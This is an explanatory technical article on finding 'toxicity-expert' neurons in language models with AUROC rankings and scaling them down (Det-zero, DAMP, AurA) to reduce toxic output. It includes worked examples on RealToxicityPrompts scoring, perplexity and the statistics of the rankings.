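# Dampening toxicity-expert neurons to reduce toxic text from language models

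## What are toxicity-expert neurons, and how is toxic generation measured?

A toxicity-expert neuron is a unit inside a language model whose activation separates toxic sentences from non-toxic ones better than chance. A family of methods uses labelled sentences to find these neurons, then silences them or scales them down during generation so that the model produces less toxic text. The best known is AurA (short for "AUROC adaptation"), which comes mostly from researchers at Apple and needs no retraining. Suau, Delobelle and colleagues (2024), in *Whispering Experts*, tested it on models of 1.5 to 40 billion parameters. Toxicity-expert neurons, which researchers identify after training, are different from the experts in "mixture-of-experts" models, which are whole sub-networks that designers include deliberately.

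### Tokens, MLP blocks and neurons

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure draws one of them, appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product of one-step probabilities:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

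Token sampling is random, so the same prompt can give a harmless continuation on one run and an abusive one on the next. Measuring toxicity therefore requires many samples. Each token also becomes part of the context for later predictions, so once the model writes an insult, it predicts the following text partly from that insult.

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Within a block, an attention layer moves information between positions in the text, and then a feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Take GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 48 blocks. Its MLP receives a vector $x$ of 1,600 numbers for each position. An expanding layer turns it into 6,400 numbers, $z = W_1x + b_1$. A non-linear function $\sigma$ then acts on each of those numbers by itself, roughly by letting positive values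 through and pushing negative ones towards zero. Finally a contracting layer brings the result back to 1,600 numbers:

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$$

Here, a neuron is one output coordinate of either linear layer, meaning one of the 6,400 entries of $z$ or the 1,600 entries of $y$. Many writers on interpretability use the word only for the 6,400 between the two linear layers. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so there are 48 × 8,000 = 384,000 neurons to examine. AurA works with the pre-activation, the neuron's value before any non-linear function.

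For a neuron in the expanding layer, one row of $W_1$ determines which inputs activate it, and one column of $W_2$ determines what it contributes to the output. These weights are separate, so a neuron that responds to insults does not necessarily make insults more likely, and experiments are needed to check whether it does.

Llama 2 and Mistral-7B use a gated variant of the MLP, called SwiGLU. It has two parallel projections of the same input, sends one of them through the non-linear function, and multiplies the two together coordinate by coordinate before contracting:

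$$y = W_{\text{down}}\big(\sigma(W_{\text{gate}}x)\odot W_{\text{up}}x\big)$$

AurA counts the outputs of all three matrices as neurons, which makes 32 × (14,336 + 14,336 + 4,096), or a little over a million, in Mistral-7B. If a method halves both a gate value and the value it multiplies, their product falls to roughly a quarter, at least where the gate value is large and positive. The same nominal dampening can therefore have a stronger effect than in an ordinary MLP.

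### What counts as toxic, and why models produce it

Research on toxic generation mostly uses the definition from Perspective API, a free service that scores online comments. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, developed the API with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition is suited to comment moderation and covers slurs, insults and threats, but it leaves out many other concerns about language models, such as politely worded falsehoods or dangerous instructions.

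Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, showed how easily models of the time produced toxic text. They first had five models (GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and two settings of CTRL) write with no prompt. Within 100 samples, the most toxic text from each model could be expected to score above 0.5 on Perspective's scale from 0 to 1, and for most of the models, 1,000 samples were enough to pass 0.9. They then gave the models the openings of real sentences from the web. Depending on the model, between 44% and 60% of even the openings that Perspective rated as non-toxic led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

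The toxicity likely comes from the training text. By Perspective's scoring, 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training set are toxic, as are 2.1% of those in an open replica of it. At least 40,000 of GPT-2's training documents were also shared on a single forum that Reddit later quarantined. These figures alone show only a correlation, but Gehman and colleagues also came closer to an experiment by training GPT-2 further on different documents. After further training on non-toxic documents, the share of harmless prompts with a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Further training on toxic documents raised it from 48% to 77%.

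Toxicity depends on the prompt as well as the training data. Even when the researchers set CTRL to write in the style of Wikipedia, it reached 44% on harmless prompts. Every model in the study, including the versions meant to be less toxic, produced a severely toxic continuation (scoring 0.9 or more) for the same 327 prompts. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, while the innocuous ones tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, like "full of". The web text used to train a model includes the ways people finish that phrase. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a large mixture-of-experts model, also reports that the toxicity of the continuations closely followed that of the prompts.

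### The RealToxicityPrompts score

The web sentences in that study became the standard test, RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Gehman and colleagues scored sentences with Perspective, drew 25,000 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and cut each sentence in half. The first half, about a dozen tokens long, is the prompt. Roughly 22,000 of the prompts are toxic and 77,000 are not. Drawing equally from each quarter makes RTP far more toxic than ordinary web text, so it is useful as a stress test but not for estimating how often a typical user would encounter abuse.

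The model under test writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and a classifier labels every continuation as toxic or not. The RTP score is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 is toxic. (The original study also reports "expected maximum toxicity", the average score of the worst continuation per prompt.)

A score built on "at least one" needs careful reading. Suppose every prompt had the same chance $p$ of a toxic continuation on each draw. The probability that all 25 draws come out clean is $(1-p)^{25}$, so the score would be

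$$S = 1 - (1-p)^{25}$$

With $p$ = 1.9%, this gives $1 - 0.981^{25} \approx 0.38$, close to GPT-2 XL's score of 0.382 before any intervention in the AurA experiments. A model can therefore score 38% while writing something toxic only about once in fifty tries. Real prompts differ widely in $p$, and because the curve flattens as $p$ grows, 1.9% is the lowest average rate that can produce a score of 38%. The average would be much higher if the toxicity were concentrated in a few prompts that nearly always lead to toxic text. Even 1.9% is not reassuring for a product, as *GLaM* describes one toxic suggestion in a hundred as very problematic for applications.

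The same curve can also make an intervention look weaker on toxic prompts than on non-toxic ones, even if it is equally effective per continuation on both. Halving $p$ from 1.9% to 0.95% lowers the score from 38% to 21%, a factor of 1.8. GPT-2 XL scores 75% on the toxic prompts alone, which corresponds to a $p$ of 5.4%. Halving that $p$ lowers the score only to about 50%, a factor of 1.5.

### Who decides what is toxic

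Everything above depends on the classifier, since people can't read 25 continuations for each of 99,000 prompts. The 2020 study used Perspective, which at the time was a neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. The researchers compared its judgements with their own and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents and 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2. This agreement is decent, but a little lower for generated text, which is what the benchmark tests.

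Researchers have relied heavily on Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) counts 241 papers that used or examined the service, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. However, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that its operators retrain it often, so scores from different dates may not be comparable. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service.

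For the AurA experiments, Suau and colleagues had already switched to an open classifier built on RoBERTa, a text-reading transformer. Of seven candidates, it agreed most closely with Perspective, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is also more lenient, flagging 41% of the texts used for that comparison, while Perspective flagged 56%. They also used 5,000 randomly chosen prompts to save computing time, and drew each token from the 50 most probable, whereas the 2020 study drew from the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. An RTP score from the AurA paper therefore doesn't measure the same thing as one from the original study, and scores can be safely compared only within a paper.

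The 2018 Jigsaw dataset contains Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity and for subtypes such as threats, insults and identity hate. Its main role in AurA is to supply the 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic sentences used to find the neurons. It is also part of the RoBERTa classifier's training data, so the same labelling conventions affect both the choice of neurons and the toxicity scores.

HONEST, a benchmark by Nozza, Bianchi and Hovy, gives a partial check on this. It has the model complete simple sentences and counts hurtful completions, such as those containing derogatory terms from a lexicon called HurtLex. A word list doesn't have the quirks of a trained classifier, but it misses insults made of ordinary words.

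### Perplexity

A model that produced nothing but commas would get a perfect RTP score. Toxicity figures therefore mean little without a measure of damage, and the usual one is perplexity, which expresses how badly a model predicts a given text. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it had to choose among six equally likely ones. On the Wikipedia text in the AurA experiments, the unmodified GPT-2 XL has a perplexity of 29.07 and Mistral-7B has 6.24. Lower perplexity is better on this text, and a good intervention should barely change it. On toxic text, perplexity should ideally rise, because a model that has become less likely to write abuse should assign it a lower probability.

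Perplexity on Wikipedia is an indirect check on the quality of generated text, though, because it measures how well the model predicts sentences that people wrote. A model can do this well while its own continuations drift off topic or stop making sense.

### From the sentiment neuron to expert units

The idea that one neuron can represent a recognisable property of text owes much to work at OpenAI. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network was trained only to predict the next byte of text, but one of its 4,096 units unexpectedly tracked whether a review was positive or negative. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096.

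When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value during generation, the model wrote praise at 1 and complaints at −1. Some of the "negative" reviews still contained cheerful sentences, perhaps because five-star reviews outnumbered one-star reviews by more than five to one in the training data. They did not know why sentiment collected in a single unit, but one of their guesses was that the recurrent network's gates, which act on each unit separately, encourage it. That guess would give little reason to expect the same in a transformer.

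Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2020), in *Finding Experts in Transformer Models*, went looking anyway, and for many more properties than sentiment. They defined a concept by examples: a set of sentences that contain it and a set that don't, with 100 to 1,000 sentences in each. They assembled 1,641 such concepts, most of them particular senses of a word, and treated every neuron as a small classifier for every concept. The neurons that classified a concept well were its "expert units". Most concepts had few of them. In the large version of RoBERTa, the median word sense had seven experts at a demanding threshold, out of 221,184 units. In GPT-2 Large the MLP's expanding layers picked up about 3.5 times as many concepts as the expanding layers in attention, and more than ten times as many as the contracting layers. (These early counts seem to include attention layers, which AurA later left out.)

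Then they forced the top experts for "bird" to be active while GPT-2 Large continued the words "Once upon a time". With 40 experts forced, the text mentioned no birds. With 60, it mentioned an invasion of house sparrows, and with 200, which is 0.048% of the units, it just repeated the word "bird". A handful of sample texts can't show how reliably this works, but these strongly suggest that the experts influence what the model writes about.

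A follow-up, Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, supplies the argument for why recognising and writing should go together. It starts from a decomposition in which $c$ is a concept and $x$ a text:

$$p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Generated text about football must be plausible, $p(x)$, and recognisably about football, $p(c \mid x)$. Other methods add an external classifier for the second factor. The hypothesis here is that the model already contains such a classifier in its expert units and uses it during generation. Because the model continues its input, football in the input makes football in the output more likely. Setting the football neurons to the values they usually take on football text imitates such an input.

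AurA is based on the assumption that this also works in reverse, so that turning down a neuron that recognises toxic text should make the model continue as though the text so far were less toxic. The bird experiment doesn't establish this. Forcing a few neurons on can be enough to bring up a subject, but turning the same few off may achieve little if many others carry the same information. Suau and colleagues recall in the AurA paper that setting the experts to zero had failed to remove concepts from the text in the 2022 work, although nobody had yet published measurements of the failure.

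## How are neurons ranked by how well they detect toxic text?

AurA scores each neuron by how well its activation alone separates toxic sentences from other sentences. The procedure comes from the 2020 work on expert units and has changed little since. The researcher runs the model on labelled text, records the activations and sorts the neurons by score.

### From labelled comments to a ranking

AurA's Jigsaw set contains 500 toxic comments and 2,000 non-toxic ones. Suau and colleagues had already used more negative examples than positive ones in 2022, reasoning that sentences without a concept vary far more than sentences with it.

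The model reads each comment without writing a reply. Every neuron has a pre-activation at every token, so a comment of 60 tokens produces 60 values per neuron. The method keeps only the largest:

$$z_m^i = \max_t \; z_{m,t}^i$$

Here $z_{m,t}^i$ is the pre-activation of neuron $m$ at token $t$ of sentence $i$. Taking the maximum over tokens gives one number per sentence, whatever its length. The maximum also suits toxicity because one slur can make a long comment toxic, and averaging over all the tokens would dilute a neuron's strong response to that word. The choice isn't settled, though. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), several of whom had also worked on AurA, averaged over tokens instead and found this more robust, although for a different intervention.

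The 2,500 comments produce a table with one row per comment and one column per neuron, where each entry is the neuron's largest pre-activation on that comment. The method treats each column as the scores of a crude classifier, which labels a comment toxic if its score exceeds some threshold. A neuron's "expertise" is the AUROC of its classifier, and the method ranks neurons by expertise.

Ranking the neurons takes little computing time. Suau and colleagues estimated in 2022 that, for GPT-2 and a concept described by 1,500 sentences, collecting the activations takes about 24 seconds on a graphics processor and scoring them takes another 13. Fine-tuning the same model on 40,000 sentences takes about 15 minutes per pass through the data.

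### AUROC and AP on seven sentences

Suppose a neuron's largest pre-activations are 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 on three toxic sentences, and 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 on four non-toxic ones. There are 3 × 4 = 12 ways to pair a toxic sentence with a non-toxic one. The values 2.1 and 1.4 are higher than all four non-toxic values, which accounts for 8 pairs, and 0.3 is higher than two of them. The toxic sentence therefore has the higher value in 10 of the 12 pairs, and the AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83. In general, with $n_1$ toxic and $n_0$ non-toxic sentences,

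$$\text{AUROC}_m = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i \in \text{toxic}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{non-toxic}} \mathbf{1}\big[z_m^i > z_m^j\big]$$

with ties counting as half. The name is short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". That curve shows, as the threshold drops, what share of the toxic sentences the classifier catches and what share of the non-toxic ones it flags by mistake. The area under it equals the share of pairs in the right order.

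The 2020 and 2022 papers used average precision (AP) instead. Sorting the seven sentences from the highest value to the lowest gives toxic, toxic, non-toxic, non-toxic, toxic, non-toxic, non-toxic. The precision at each toxic sentence is the share of sentences up to and including that one that are toxic. The three precisions are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/5, and the AP is their average, 0.87.

The two scores are similar here, but their chance levels differ. A neuron unrelated to toxicity has an expected AUROC of 0.5, regardless of how many sentences of each kind there are. Its AP will be close to the share of toxic sentences in the data, which is 0.43 in this example and 0.20 in AurA's set of comments. If each of the four non-toxic sentences appeared ten times, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the AP would fall to 0.71 because 20 non-toxic sentences would come before the third toxic one. The neuron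 itself would not have changed. In the 2022 concept sets, which had 100 to 1,000 sentences on each side, the chance level of AP could range from about 0.09 to 0.5, so the same AP could be mediocre for one concept and excellent for another. Suau and colleagues gave this as their reason for switching to AUROC. The switch also gives AurA a natural cut-off, since 0.5 is the chance level in every model.

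AP and AUROC can also rank neurons differently. A neuron that responds to one slur might rank the 100 comments containing it above all others and order the remaining 2,400 at random. Its AUROC would be only 0.60, but its AP would be about 0.42. Another neuron, with slightly higher values on toxic comments of every kind, could have the same AUROC but an AP of only about 0.27. Ranking by AP therefore favours the neuron that detects one kind of abuse very reliably, while ranking by AUROC does not distinguish between the two.

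The choice between AP and AUROC seems to matter little for deciding which neurons to silence. Suau and colleagues silenced the top neurons of MPT-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, once using each ranking. As they silenced more neurons, the trade-off between toxicity and perplexity was similar for both. They compared only outcomes, on one model and with only the non-toxic prompts of RealToxicityPrompts, so the result doesn't show how many top neurons the two rankings share.

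### Which layers, and how many neurons

AurA ranks the outputs of the linear layers in the MLP blocks and leaves out attention. Suau and colleagues describe this as following the 2022 work, but that search included attention. An appendix to the 2022 paper counts nine units per block for each dimension of GPT-2's internal vector, four of them in attention. GPT-2 Large has 1,280 dimensions and 36 blocks, which makes 9 × 1,280 × 36 = 414,720 units, compared with 230,400 for an MLP-only search. AurA may miss some experts by leaving out attention, since the 2020 search found experts there.

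The table shows how many neurons Suau and colleagues searched in each model, and how many had an AUROC above 0.5.

| Model | Neurons searched | AUROC above 0.5 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 383,651 | 99,042 | 26% |
| MPT-7B | 655,178 | 170,256 | 26% |
| Falcon-7B | 726,987 | 205,311 | 28% |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 726,986 | 225,389 | 31% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 835,491 | 211,338 | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 1,048,465 | 238,786 | 23% |
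| MPT-30B | 1,720,122 | 521,920 | 30% |
| Falcon-40B | 2,454,837 | 573,540 | 23% |

The best neuron in each model detects toxic text well, with an AUROC ranging from roughly 0.85 in GPT-2 XL to 0.9 in Mistral-7B. This range follows from AurA's dampening factors, which it computes from the AUROC and which go down to roughly 0.2 to 0.3. The RoBERTa classifier used to score the generated text does better, with an AUROC of 0.98. Larger models don't seem to have better individual detectors, since the two largest have the most neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 but not the highest scores.

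### Chance, and the missing half

With over a million neurons and only 2,500 comments, some neurons will look like toxicity detectors by luck. For a neuron unrelated to toxicity, the standard error of the AUROC is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}} = \sqrt{\frac{2501}{12 \times 500 \times 2000}} \approx 0.014$$

About 95% of such neurons should score between 0.47 and 0.53, and about half should score above 0.5. If all the neurons in Mistral-7B were of this kind, roughly 524,000 of them would count as experts under AurA's cut-off, but only about 280 would score above 0.55, and probably none above 0.57. The neurons at the top of the ranking, with scores of 0.85 or more, therefore do detect whatever distinguishes the two groups of comments. Whether a neuron in the long tail just above 0.5 counts as an expert may depend on which comments were sampled.

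A higher cut-off would remove most of this tail. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) uses one in models that take images as well as text. It keeps AurA's AUROC score and its maximum, now taken over image and text tokens together, but makes the cut-off adjustable. It also uses more data, 2,163 toxic examples and as many non-toxic ones, which lowers the standard error to about 0.009. However, someone has to choose the cut-off, which AurA's fixed one was meant to avoid.

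In every model in the table, only 23% to 31% of neurons score above 0.5, whereas about half would if most neurons had nothing to do with toxicity. Most neurons therefore reach a lower maximum on toxic comments than on non-toxic ones, and this imbalance is too large and consistent to be explained by sampling error.

One possible explanation is the length of the comments. A maximum over many tokens tends to be higher than a maximum over few. Suppose a neuron's pre-activations are independent random draws unrelated to toxicity, and compare a toxic comment of 40 tokens with a non-toxic one of 60. The highest of the 100 values is equally likely to be at any token, so it falls in the toxic comment with probability 40/100. If all toxic and non-toxic comments had these lengths, the neuron's expected AUROC would be 0.40 rather than 0.50. Activations at neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the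 real effect would be smaller, but shorter toxic comments could still lower most neurons' AUROCs below 0.5. Scoring the neurons again on comments matched for length would test this. If the explanation is right, the chance level for these data is slightly below 0.5, and AurA's cut-off is stricter than it looks.

AurA also does not dampen neurons with an AUROC far below 0.5, even though a neuron at 0.2 separates the comments as well as one at 0.8, only in the opposite direction. This is easier to justify for the expanding layer of an ordinary MLP, where the non-linear function mostly suppresses negative values. The outputs of the contracting layer don't pass through such a function, so a large negative value can carry as much information as a large positive one. Taking the maximum over tokens discards most of the information in those negative values.

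*Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026) avoids this problem by using the absolute difference between a neuron's average activation on toxic prompts and on neutral prompts, so it can also select neurons that respond less to toxic text. It first adds up these differences to rank whole layers, then selects the neurons in a layer whose difference exceeds the 90th percentile. Unlike AUROC, which stays the same if all of a neuron's activations are multiplied by ten, this measure depends on scale. A neuron with large activations can show a large difference even if its values on the two kinds of text overlap heavily. The percentile cut-off also selects about a tenth of the neurons in a layer even if none of them detects toxicity well.

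None of these scores can correct for a poor choice of sentences. If the toxic comments contain more capital letters or more uses of "you" than the non-toxic ones, neurons that respond to capitals or to "you" will get a high AUROC, and the standard error will not reflect this bias. The problem is somewhat smaller in *SGM*, because Wang and colleagues made each non-toxic example by rewriting a toxic response to the same image, so the two differ less in subject.

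### Testing the ranking by switching neurons on

A high score shows only that a neuron's activation correlates with a label. To test whether highly ranked neurons also affect what the model writes, Suau and colleagues forced them on in 2022, a procedure they called self-conditioning. They interpreted the decomposition behind expert units, $p(x \mid c) \propto p(c \mid x)\,p(x)$, as Geoffrey Hinton's "product of experts". If the expert units supply $p(c \mid x)$, forcing more of them on should bring more of the concept into the text, until $p(x)$ loses its influence and the text becomes incoherent.

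The intervention, for a concept $c$ and the $k$ units with the highest AP (the set $Q_k$), is

$$do(c,k):\quad z_m := \mathbb{E}\big[z_m \mid c \text{ is present}\big] \quad \text{for all } m \in Q_k$$

Judea Pearl's *do* notation means setting a variable to a chosen value instead of observing it. The researchers find a unit's maximum output for each sentence that contains the concept, average these maxima, and fix the unit at that average for every input.

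In the "bird" example, forcing 60 units produced text that mentioned sparrows, and forcing about 200 of the 414,720 produced only repetition. Other examples suggest that the ranking score, AP, also predicts whether the intervention works. For "smoke", "gold" and "retirement", where the best unit has an AP above 0.99, forcing 60 units was enough to produce readable sentences containing the concept. For one sense of "work", where the best unit reaches only 0.85, forcing 40 units produced no text about work, and forcing 100 produced broken text that kept repeating the word. These are a few chosen samples, so they are illustrations more than evidence.

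In the gender experiment, Suau and colleagues gave GPT-2 Medium over a thousand sentence openings such as "The nurse said that", built from occupations and short templates. For each opening, they generated 100 continuations at every strength of intervention and estimated the probability of "she" or "her" and of "he" or "his". The two probabilities became equal at a median of about 15 forced units for the concept "woman", or 0.0067% of the units searched, and about 4 for "man". The openings that needed more than 20 units mostly involved stereotyped occupations. For "man", 15 of the 16 such openings were about nurses, and for "woman" they included warriors, priests and footballers. The stronger the model's initial bias for an occupation, the more units it took to reach parity, with correlations of −0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man" (the signs differ because the biases run in opposite directions).

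They compared the result with two other methods. FUDGE, by Yang and Klein, uses a separately trained network to adjust the probabilities of the next token. PPLM-BoW, by Dathathri and colleagues, shifts the model's internal state to make words from a given list more likely. The median perplexity of the generated text at parity, as measured by the older model GPT, was:

| Method | Inducing "woman" | Inducing "man" |
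|---|---|---|
| Forcing expert units | 69.5 | 64.6 |
| FUDGE | 85.4 | 83.3 |
| PPLM-BoW | 288.2 | 262.5 |

Forcing the expert neurons did the least damage, but the comparison isn't quite even. FUDGE and PPLM-BoW each received a one-word list, "woman" or "man", while the expert method had at least a hundred sentences to define each concept. A method given a one-word list can succeed simply by repeating the word. For the openings that needed the strongest conditioning, FUDGE had a probability above 0.9 of producing the word itself when it reached parity. Suau and colleagues accept that a richer list might have helped both methods.

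A further experiment tested the ranking, since 15 other units might have reached parity as well as the top few did. The researchers forced 30 units at a time, starting with the top 30 and moving down the ranking, and also forced ten random sets of 30. They measured the probability of "he" after "The nurse said that" while forcing the experts for "man", and the probability of "she" after "The doctor said that" while forcing those for "woman". In both cases, the top 30 gave the highest probability, and the effect mostly declined further down the ranking. It rose again for the units ranked 121 to 150 for "man" and 91 to 120 for "woman", so some influential units ranked well below the top. These results are good support for the ranking as a rough guide, but they come from two sentence openings and one pair of concepts.

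Forcing units on also differs from turning them down, as the failure of zeroing in the 2022 work suggests. For toxicity, Suau and colleagues later ran their own control on MPT-7B, scaling down randomly chosen neurons. This raised perplexity and left toxicity almost unchanged, whereas scaling down the top-ranked neurons reduced toxicity. The ranking therefore helps identify which neurons matter for toxic output, but not what each of them does.

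### Scoring neurons one at a time

The procedure relies on the assumption that a neuron's importance can be measured from that neuron alone. The sentiment neuron reported in 2017 is some precedent for this. But Suau and colleagues list the assumption as a limitation of their 2022 work, and suggest that studying neurons jointly might capture more abstract concepts, such as poetry or a formal style.

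Scoring neurons separately can miss information that only a combination of them carries. Suppose neuron B's activation depends only on the subject of a conversation, and neuron A's activation is the same except that it is 1 higher when the text is toxic. Subtracting B from A then detects toxicity perfectly. But B alone has an AUROC of 0.5, and if the subject makes both activations vary widely (say, with a standard deviation of 3), A's AUROC is only about 0.59. A would rank far down the list, and B would appear irrelevant.

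The ranking doesn't show when neurons are redundant. If 30 neurons all respond to the same swear word, all 30 will rank highly. A method that acts on only the top few hundred neurons may then thoroughly suppress one kind of abuse but miss another. AurA is less prone to this because it acts on every neuron that scores above 0.5.

A neuron can also respond to more than one concept. In 2020, Suau and colleagues compared the top 1% of units in RoBERTa-large for different word senses. The lists for "chair" and "table", both meaning furniture, shared about 63% of their units (46% of all the units on either list). Unrelated lists of that size would share about 1%. Toxicity experts may likewise overlap with experts for anger, informal speech or the groups of people that abuse tends to target, and a toxicity score alone can't show this.

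AurA scores every neuron in the unmodified model. Once it has changed the early layers, the later ones receive different inputs, and their neurons may no longer separate toxic from non-toxic text as they did when scored. Rodríguez and colleagues account for this in their own method by fitting the layers in order, running the model with the earlier adjustments in place before fitting the next layer. They found this more effective than fitting all the layers at once. Within each layer, they still treat every activation separately, as AurA does, partly because a joint adjustment of millions of activations would require a lot of computation and be hard to estimate.

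The best argument for scoring neurons separately is that joint weights are hard to estimate. With 2,500 comments and a million neurons, a linear classifier that used all the neurons could almost certainly fit the labels perfectly, even if they were shuffled at random, so its weights would be a poor guide to which neurons matter. A single neuron's AUROC requires no fitted weights, so chance affects it only through sampling error and the selection among many neurons, and both effects are small at the top of the ranking.

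## How are the ranked neurons silenced or scaled down?

Once the neurons are ranked, someone still has to decide how many to act on and how much of each one's signal to let through. In the AurA paper, Suau and colleagues compared three methods. Det-zero sets the top neurons to zero, DAMP multiplies them by one shared constant, and AurA multiplies every neuron that detects toxicity better than chance by its own factor.

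### Det-zero: silencing the top neurons

Det-zero works like the earlier procedure for inducing a concept, except that it fixes the $k$ best experts at zero:

$$z_m := 0 \quad \text{for all } m \in Q_k$$

In 2022, Suau and colleagues found that zeroing expert units failed to remove concepts, but they still thought the units worth trying against aggressive language. Their results two years later were slightly more encouraging. On MPT-7B, the best choice of $k$ lowered the RTP score by a factor of 1.1 and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.06. But zeroing more than about 2,000 neurons, or 0.3% of those searched, raised both perplexity and toxicity. A damaged model may spread its probability over unlikely words, some of them offensive, but this is a guess. Zeroing all 170,256 neurons with an AUROC above 0.5 raised perplexity above 1,000, which means the model predicted Wikipedia text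 about as well as if it were guessing at random among a thousand candidates for each token.

Zeroing probably does so much damage because a toxicity expert rarely responds to toxicity alone. Suppose a neuron outputs 3 on an insult, 1.5 on an angry but polite complaint and 0.3 on a weather report. Later layers may use the difference between the complaint and the weather report for purposes unrelated to abuse. Det-zero sets all three values to 0, so it erases that difference along with the response to the insult.

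### DAMP: one factor for the top neurons

DAMP multiplies each of the top $k$ neurons by a constant $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_m := \alpha\, z_m \quad \text{for all } m \in Q_k$$

With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the three values above become 1.5, 0.75 and 0.15. This weakens the neuron's influence, but later layers can still distinguish the complaint from the weather report. Suau and colleagues conjecture that information about the context therefore keeps passing through the network, so more neurons can be dampened before the model breaks. The results on MPT-7B fit this conjecture. Halving the activations worked for up to about 4,000 neurons, while Det-zero was already failing at half that number. The best combination of $k$ and $\alpha$ lowered the RTP score by a factor of 2.3 and raised perplexity by 0.92.

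To find such combinations, the researchers plotted toxicity against perplexity for many settings. The settings that no other setting beats on both measures form a "Pareto front", and a method is better if its front lies closer to low toxicity and low perplexity. They varied $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and 0.5 was a good compromise on most models. On Mistral-7B the best $\alpha$ was 0, which makes DAMP identical to Det-zero. Suau and colleagues attribute this to Mistral's different architecture, which has a gated MLP, but did not test this explanation.

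The best $k$ differs between models, so each new model needs its own search, which takes a lot of computation. Testing one setting on 5,000 prompts, with 25 continuations per prompt and up to 20 tokens per continuation, means generating up to 2.5 million tokens and classifying 125,000 texts. Testing eleven values of $\alpha$ at one fixed $k$ would mean generating up to 27.5 million tokens. Scoring the neurons takes only one pass over 2,500 comments.

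A control on MPT-7B applied DAMP to randomly chosen neurons, which raised perplexity but hardly changed toxicity. This makes it unlikely that DAMP lowers toxicity scores simply by damaging the model so that it writes gibberish, which contains fewer recognisable insults.

The control also partly tests the effect of dampening weak experts. About 26% of MPT-7B's neurons have an AUROC above 0.5, so 4,000 neurons drawn at random from the whole search would include around 1,000 of them, nearly all just slightly above chance. Halving those barely changed toxicity. A stricter control would draw the random neurons from the same layers as the experts and match them for typical activation size, because top-ranked neurons may differ from the average neuron in other ways besides their response to toxic text.

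### AurA: a factor for each neuron

AurA removes the search by computing each neuron's factor from its AUROC. Suau and colleagues first rescale the AUROC to a "Gini coefficient", which is 0 for a classifier at chance and 1 for a perfect one, and then subtract it from 1:

$$\alpha_m = 1 - 2\,(\text{AUROC}_m - 0.5) = 2\,(1 - \text{AUROC}_m)$$

AurA multiplies the pre-activation $z_m$ by $\alpha_m = 2(1 - \text{AUROC})$ for each neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 and leaves all other neurons unchanged. Since the AUROC is the share of toxic and non-toxic sentence pairs in the right order, the factor is twice the share in the wrong order. For the neuron in the seven-sentence example, 2 of the 12 pairs were in the wrong order, so its AUROC is 10/12, or 0.83, and its factor is 2 × 2/12, or 0.33.

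| AUROC | AurA's factor | DAMP with $\alpha$ = 0.5, if in the top $k$ | Det-zero, if in the top $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |

AurA silences a neuron only if its AUROC is perfect, and no model has such a neuron. The strongest toxicity experts get factors of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so they keep about a fifth or more of their pre-activation. A neuron that scores above 0.5 by chance loses very little. The standard error of 0.014 in the AUROC becomes 0.028 in the factor, so a neuron unrelated to toxicity will rarely get a factor below 0.94. Because AurA scales neurons in this way, it can act on 170,256 of them in MPT-7B, while Det-zero fails at a little over 2,000.

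AurA shrinks the neuron's signal on all text, toxic or not. When the factor is applied to the seven sentences, the neuron's values on the three toxic ones fall from 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3 to 0.70, 0.47 and 0.10. Its values on the four non-toxic ones go from 1.0, 0.5, 0.2 and −0.1 to 0.33, 0.17, 0.07 and −0.03. The toxic average falls from 1.27 to 0.42, close to the non-toxic average before dampening, which was 0.40. The non-toxic average falls to 0.13.

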